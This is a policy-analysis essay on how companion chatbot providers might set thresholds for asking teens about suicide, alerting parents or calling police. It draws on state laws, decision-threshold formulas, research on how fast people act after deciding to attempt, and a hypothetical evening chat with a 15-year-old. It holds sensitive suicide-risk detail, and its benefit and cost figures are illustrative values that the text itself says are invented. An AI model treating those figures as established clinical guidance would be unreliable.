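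Lawmakers have partly addressed the problem by requiring companies to look for signs of risk. New York requires reasonable efforts to detect it, and Washington requires reasonable methods. A company that deliberately ignored obvious danger would struggle to meet either standard. Adam's Law requires a documented risk assessment before a company releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and independent audits starting by 2029. Auditors could ask why a company with millions of teenage users had never identified one in danger. But companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032, and they may be the most tempted to save money on detection.

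*Tarasoff* offers a more direct solution. Under its standard, a therapist is responsible for failing to recognise a danger that a competent colleague would have seen. Applied to chatbots, that standard would remove the legal advantage companies gain by not checking for risk. But courts would need to decide what a competent detector should have caught, and even psychologists often disagree about when risk begins. Courts could at least hold a company responsible for missing explicit statements of intent that ordinary detectors reliably find.

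Reporting requirements also affect companies' incentives. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot brought it up, according to a California Legislature analysis. Starting in July 2027, the final law requires them to report how many crisis referrals they issued. A count of detections could make the company with the best detector appear to have the most dangerous product. A count of referrals is less damaging, but it doesn't show how many users the company missed, and a company can raise it by showing a hotline to everyone.

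Some people would protect companies that follow the rules in good faith from liability. Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* proposes a narrow defence for companies that adopt specified safeguards, including a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services. This would reduce the legal risk of running a detector. But if providing a hotline number were enough to qualify for the defence, a company that knew a teen had a plan for that night would have little legal reason to do anything else. California chose not to offer that protection, so a company that complies with Adam's Law can still be sued under other laws.

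Federal law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they know of it, and limits their liability for reporting. It doesn't require them to search for it, though many large companies do. A similar rule for suicide risk could protect a company that alerts a parent in good faith and turns out to be wrong, but leave it liable if it ignores a danger that its own reviewer has confirmed. The rule would also need to require detection, because a teen's private chat may have no other reader, while anyone who comes across a photograph of abuse can report it.

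## Choosing a threshold for each intervention

Suppose a company reviewer thinks there is a one in ten chance that a 15-year-old is in serious danger. If the company alerts parents in every such case, nine in ten alerts will be false. Sending them may still be right, depending on how much a correct alert helps and how much a false one hurts.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the risk is real, B the net benefit of acting on a true case, and C the cost of acting on a false one. On average, acting gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger than the loss, which rearranges to:

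p > C / (B + C)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces this rule to Pauker and Kassirer, who used it to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula and adds that the balance between the two harms is subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. The formula can also be used to work out the balance that a given threshold implies. As *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains, a doctor who treats patients at a 5% risk is implicitly counting a missed case as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

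The values in the table are invented. They measure harm relative to one unnecessary safety question, so a false parent alert counts as 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary question.

| Intervention | What counts as a true case | B | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the chat | Any suicidal thoughts | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Parent alert | Intent, a plan or a recent attempt | 900 | 100 | 10% |
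| Police visit | An attempt under way or about to begin | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

The decision to use an intervention should depend on the probability of the specific risk it addresses. For example, a reviewer might estimate that a teen has a 60% chance of having suicidal thoughts, an 8% chance of intending to act on them, and a 1% chance of attempting suicide that night. At these probabilities, the chatbot should ask how she is, but the company should not alert her parents or call the police.

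The benefit of a police visit, B, is only 2,000, far less than the value of a life, because it is an average over all true cases and includes only what the visit adds. Many teens in danger would survive the night without a visit. In the German study *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, about 33% of those who had made a suicide plan attempted suicide within the same year, compared with 17% of those who had had suicidal thoughts. The police also add little if a parent is already in the room. If an attempt is under way and no parent answers, B could be 18,000, which would lower the threshold for calling emergency services to 10%.

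Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same thing twice. If a provider defines a true case as a teen who will attempt suicide, p already includes the chance of an attempt, and reducing B for that chance would count it again. The table avoids this problem by defining true cases by the teen's present state.

A detector's score usually can't go straight into the formula as a probability. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, complain that suicide researchers have almost entirely overlooked calibration, meaning whether about 10% of the people a model gives a 10% risk turn out to be cases. Suppose developers train a detector on examples of which half are risky, and it gives a teen a score of 0.9. If half of all users were at risk, as in the training set, the probability that she is at risk would be 90%. If only 0.15% of users are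 at risk, the same evidence implies a probability of about 1.3%.

The same detector can be good enough for one intervention and harmful for another. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* argues for choosing cut-offs by net benefit instead of the share of flags that are correct. Net benefit is the number of true flags minus the number of false ones, with each false flag weighted by C / B. In the earlier example, a detector with a specificity of 0.98 raised 1,380 true flags and about 20,000 false ones per million users. If each flag leads to a question, C / B is 1/50 and the net benefit is 1,380 − 20,000/50, or 980. If each flag leads to a parent alert, C / B is 1/9 and the net benefit is 1,380 − 20,000/9, or about −840, so sending no alerts would be better.

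Published estimates also show that mild interventions need little certainty. Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite an economic study of American primary care, which found that safety planning and phone calls were cost-effective if at least 0.8% of the patients predicted to attempt suicide did so. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the figure was 1.7%. A phone call from a clinic is much less likely to damage a family's trust than a parent alert, so these figures can't set the threshold for an alert.

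### What waiting is worth

The formula so far assumes that the provider must act now or never. The provider can also wait for a reviewer or for the teen's next message. Waiting avoids some false alerts, but a correct alert may help less if it arrives later.

Call the benefit lost by waiting W. In the simplest case, the provider learns the truth while it waits, so it sends no false alerts and gains p × (B − W). Acting immediately is better only if:

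p > C / (W + C)

This is the original formula with W in place of B. Suppose a teen talks about harming herself this weekend, and an hour's delay loses 1% of the alert's benefit, or 9 units. Acting immediately is then worthwhile only if the reviewer is more than 92% sure. If she seems likely to act tonight and an hour's delay would lose half the benefit, the threshold drops to 18%. A real review leaves some uncertainty, so waiting is worth somewhat less than this calculation assumes, and the provider should act immediately at somewhat lower levels of certainty.

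### From the decision to the attempt

How dangerous an hour's delay is depends on how quickly people act on a decision to attempt suicide. In Simon and colleagues' *Characteristics of impulsive suicide attempts and attempters* (2001), 24% of 153 people aged 13 to 34 who had survived a nearly lethal attempt said they had acted within five minutes of deciding to.

For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 adults at an Austrian hospital within three days of a suicide attempt. About 74% said they had acted within ten minutes of deciding to, and 48% within ten minutes of the first suicidal thought of that episode. Patients who had taken longer had a stronger intent to die, so the cases that leave more time to intervene may also be more dangerous. An Indian study by Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, *Duration of suicide process among suicide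 attempters*, found a median duration of 30 minutes, with about a quarter of patients taking more than two hours.

Evidence on teens is similar, though it covers a wider range of behaviour. *Deliberate self-harm within an international community sample of young people* (Madge, Hewitt and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey of more than 30,000 pupils in seven countries, most aged 15 or 16. Of those who had harmed themselves in the past year, 48% had decided to do so less than an hour beforehand, 23% between an hour and a week, and 29% more than a week. Only 59% gave wanting to die as one of their reasons, so the figures include a lot of non-suicidal self-injury. *Psychosocial Aspects of Deliberate Physical Suicide Attempts by Children and Adolescents* also reports that more than half of the young people it covers had attempted suicide spontaneously.

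Some people never pass through the stages a detector looks for. *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients* (Bryan, Allen and colleagues, 2023) followed adult patients of American military clinics for a year, during which 52 attempted suicide or came very close. Only 38.5% reported suicidal thoughts, then a plan, then the behaviour. Another 44% had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and 17% reported neither beforehand. For 58%, the thoughts or plans began on the same day as the behaviour or later.

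All these findings rely on survivors' memories, so they exclude people who died. Deisenhammer and colleagues note that survivors may also play down or exaggerate what they did. Their patients were recalling the last three days, while Bryan and colleagues asked people to date events from the previous six or twelve months. Teens' accounts can change within weeks. In *24-Hour warning signs for adolescent suicide attempts*, King, Gipson Allen and colleagues (2023) texted surveys every two weeks to teens who had visited an emergency department and had at least one risk factor. Of the 274 who reported a suicide attempt in these surveys, 95 said on the phone soon afterwards that they hadn't made one.

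King and colleagues compared the day before a suicide attempt with an earlier day, usually the one before that, for 105 teens. They were looking for signs of immediate danger, whereas most earlier research shows who is at risk but not when, according to *Suicide Prevention in Youth*. On the day before the attempt, teens were more likely to communicate suicidal thoughts, withdraw from other people and have a serious conflict with a parent. Their parents noticed the withdrawal and the suicidal communication. Some attempts that feel sudden may therefore give a few hours' warning, but that warning could come after an argument with the parent who would receive the alert.

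### What an hour's review can and can't catch

If a teen decides to attempt suicide during a chat and acts within ten minutes, an alert that takes an hour will arrive too late, and so will most that take 20 minutes. Only the chatbot can respond in that time, which is a strong reason for it to ask about the teen's safety and offer a crisis line before anyone reviews the conversation.

The studies, however, start with people who attempted suicide and look backwards, so they don't show that an alert loses half its benefit within an hour. Most teens who write about intent won't attempt suicide in the next hour, and for them a reviewed alert still arrives in time. There is also time for review when a flag comes days before a decision, as when a teen mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and decides to act on Thursday.

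A parent can also help without knowing when the danger will come. If a father locks away dangerous items, the home will be safer during a crisis a week later, even if it lasts only ten minutes and nobody could have predicted it. This favours alerting some parents before there is any sign of a decision to act, even though the evidence is weaker then.

### The case for each rule

A provider could alert a parent the first time a teen mentions suicidal thoughts. This is the fastest rule and the easiest to explain to families, because nobody has to judge how serious the teen is. It could help some people stricter rules miss, like the 44% of Bryan and colleagues' patients who had suicidal thoughts but no plan. But such thoughts are common. In Madge and colleagues' survey, 30% of girls and 12.5% of boys had harmed themselves or thought about it in the past year. If they all told a chatbot, a first-mention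 rule that included self-harm would alert the parents of nearly a third of 15- and 16-year-old girls.

Providers could instead alert a parent only when a reviewer sees intent, a plan or acute danger, which is close to what OpenAI describes. Parents would receive few alerts and could take each one seriously, and teens could talk about passive thoughts in private. But a high threshold misses people, as Spittal and colleagues found with suicide prediction models. Teens may also deny having a plan when they have one. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 29% of the people with suicidal thoughts who said they had never made a plan had nonetheless made preparations.

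A provider could instead look for a pattern over several days, which suits teens whose messages are worrying only when read together. Their parents may then have time to find a therapist before a crisis. But a new user has no history to compare with, and a pattern may take a week to emerge, which is too late for a teen who decides to self-harm within ten minutes.

The chatbot could also ask the teen first, which has almost no downside, and the provider could alert a parent if her answer is worrying or she doesn't reply. Suppose a vague remark implies a 5% chance of intent, and 70% of teens with intent would give a worrying answer or none, compared with 10% of the others. A worrying answer or silence would raise the probability to 27%, well above the 10% threshold for an alert. A reassuring answer would lower it to under 2%.

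Nepal and colleagues distinguish questions about immediate risk, feelings, and getting help. Asking whether she is safe right now helps estimate p. Asking who else knows, or what makes it hard to tell others, helps estimate B, because the answer may show whether her parents are likely to help. Asking only what happened today could keep her talking without helping to estimate either.

This rule depends on the chatbot asking reliably. When Areias and colleagues gave chatbots a safety protocol at the moment their detector confirmed risk, the estimated probability that psychologists would consider the response proportionate rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B. But teens can push back, and on five criteria that Mock and colleagues examined, chatbots' failure rates changed more when the simulated teen declined help or challenged a limit than when she disclosed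 less. A provider should test its questions both on teens who object to them and on teens who say little.

### One conversation under all four rules

A hypothetical 15-year-old has an account linked to her mother's. One evening she sends the chatbot five messages and gets five replies.

At 9:00 she asks for help with a history essay and says she is too tired to care about it. The chatbot suggests an outline. At 9:10, in turn 3, she writes that her family would have an easier time without her. The chatbot asks directly whether she is thinking about suicide. At 9:14, in turn 5, she answers that she sometimes wishes she wouldn't wake up but would never do anything. The chatbot mentions the crisis line and asks what happened today.

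At 9:25, in turn 7, she says she had a terrible argument with her mother and has been ignoring her friends since the weekend. The chatbot asks who could be with her tonight. At 9:40, in turn 9, she replies that nobody could, that she can't do another day of this, and that she has written her brother a letter. In turn 10 the chatbot asks whether she is thinking about killing herself tonight. She doesn't answer.

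The letter could be a goodbye or an apology to her brother for the shouting. If it is an apology, "another day of this" might mean another day of arguments.

| Rule | When her mother gets an alert | What the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First mention | 9:14, after turn 5 | She has just said she wouldn't act, and the alert may end the chat before she mentions the letter |
| Danger confirmed by a reviewer | By 10:40 if the review takes up to an hour after turn 9 | If the letter is a goodbye, the alert may come too late |
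| Pattern over days | Not that evening, if she has never written about her mood before | The system has too little history to recognise the danger |
| Ask first | 9:50, after ten minutes without a reply to turn 10 | It accepts her denial in turn 5, and she may have stopped replying for a harmless reason |

After three weeks of worrying chats, the pattern rule could have alerted her mother days earlier, before the argument. The first-mention rule would have too, if she had mentioned suicidal thoughts in any of those chats. So the order in which the rules act depends on her history as well as this conversation.

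If the letter was an apology and she has gone downstairs to make peace with her mother, the alerts under the first-mention and ask-first rules are both false alarms when judged by her intent. A reviewer might make the same mistake, because only the girl knows what the letter says. Her mother may still be glad to learn that something is wrong, but the girl might not confide in the chatbot again.

We can use the formulas to estimate when to act if we guess at the probabilities. Suppose there is a 4% chance after turn 5 that she has intent or a plan, and a 30% chance after turn 9. With the values above, the threshold for an alert is 10%, so an alert is justified after turn 9 but not after turn 5. The provider then has to decide how long to wait before sending it. If an hour's delay would lose half the benefit, waiting is justified only while the probability is below 18%, so the provider shouldn't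 wait the full hour. If a ten-minute delay would lose a tenth of the benefit, that limit is 53%, so it is reasonable to give her ten minutes to answer.

The provider could therefore put the conversation at the front of the review queue at 9:40 and send the alert at 9:50 unless her answer or the reviewer gives a good reason not to. This combines the ask-first rule with human review without making the alert wait for the reviewer to finish.

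### The values that separate the rules

People who agree on every fact about this girl could still choose different rules because they disagree about how harmful a false alert is. With a benefit of 900, rating that harm at 20 would lower the threshold to about 2%, and alerting her mother after turn 5 would make sense. Rating it at 900 would raise the threshold to 50%, and an alert wouldn't be justified even after turn 9.

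Research can measure part of this harm, such as how many teens lose trust in their parents. How much that loss matters is a judgement on which the teen, her parents and the provider may differ. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for such differences by giving the harm an extra weight that depends on the decision-maker. Even psychologists often disagree about what is proportionate. In Areias and colleagues' study, psychologists' agreement on whether a chatbot had escalated appropriately was only 0.43 after correcting for chance.

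The threshold for alerting a parent also depends on how likely the parent is to help. Suppose alerting a parent about a teen in danger has a benefit of 1,000 if the parent responds well and a harm of 1,000 if the parent makes things worse. If 95% of parents respond well, the average benefit is 900, as in the table. At 80%, the benefit drops to 600 and the threshold rises to 14%. At 60%, the benefit is 200 and the threshold is 33%. If the parent is as likely to harm the teen as to help, the benefit is zero, and the provider should find someone else to contact even if the teen is certainly in danger. The provider therefore can't rely on an average across families to decide whether to alert the father of a girl who has written that she is afraid of him.

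Finally, the formula considers one teen at a time, but an alert may also lead other teens to stop confiding in the chatbot. Suppose 1,000 teens would mention suicidal thoughts if there were no alerts, and 40 of them are in serious danger. Reviewers alert the parents of 36 of these, and of 24 others by mistake. If no teens stayed silent, the alerts would have a net benefit of 36 × 900 − 24 × 100, or 30,000, leaving aside delay. But each teen who stays silent loses the chatbot's question, worth 50, and any chance of an alert. Using the rates of silence from the earlier calculation, alerts leave the group 24,400 better off if 7% stay silent and 8,400 worse off if 48% do. With these values, the benefit of alerts equals the loss from silence when 37.5% of the teens stay silent.

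Alerting at the first mention does much worse by the same calculation, because it sends 960 false alerts to reach all 40 teens in danger. The group ends up 60,000 worse off, even without counting the harm from teens staying silent. The first-mention rule does slightly better than reviewed alerts if the harm from a false alert is only 20, an hour's review halves the benefit, and equally many teens stay silent under both rules. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because the first-mention rule gives teens more reason to stay silent.
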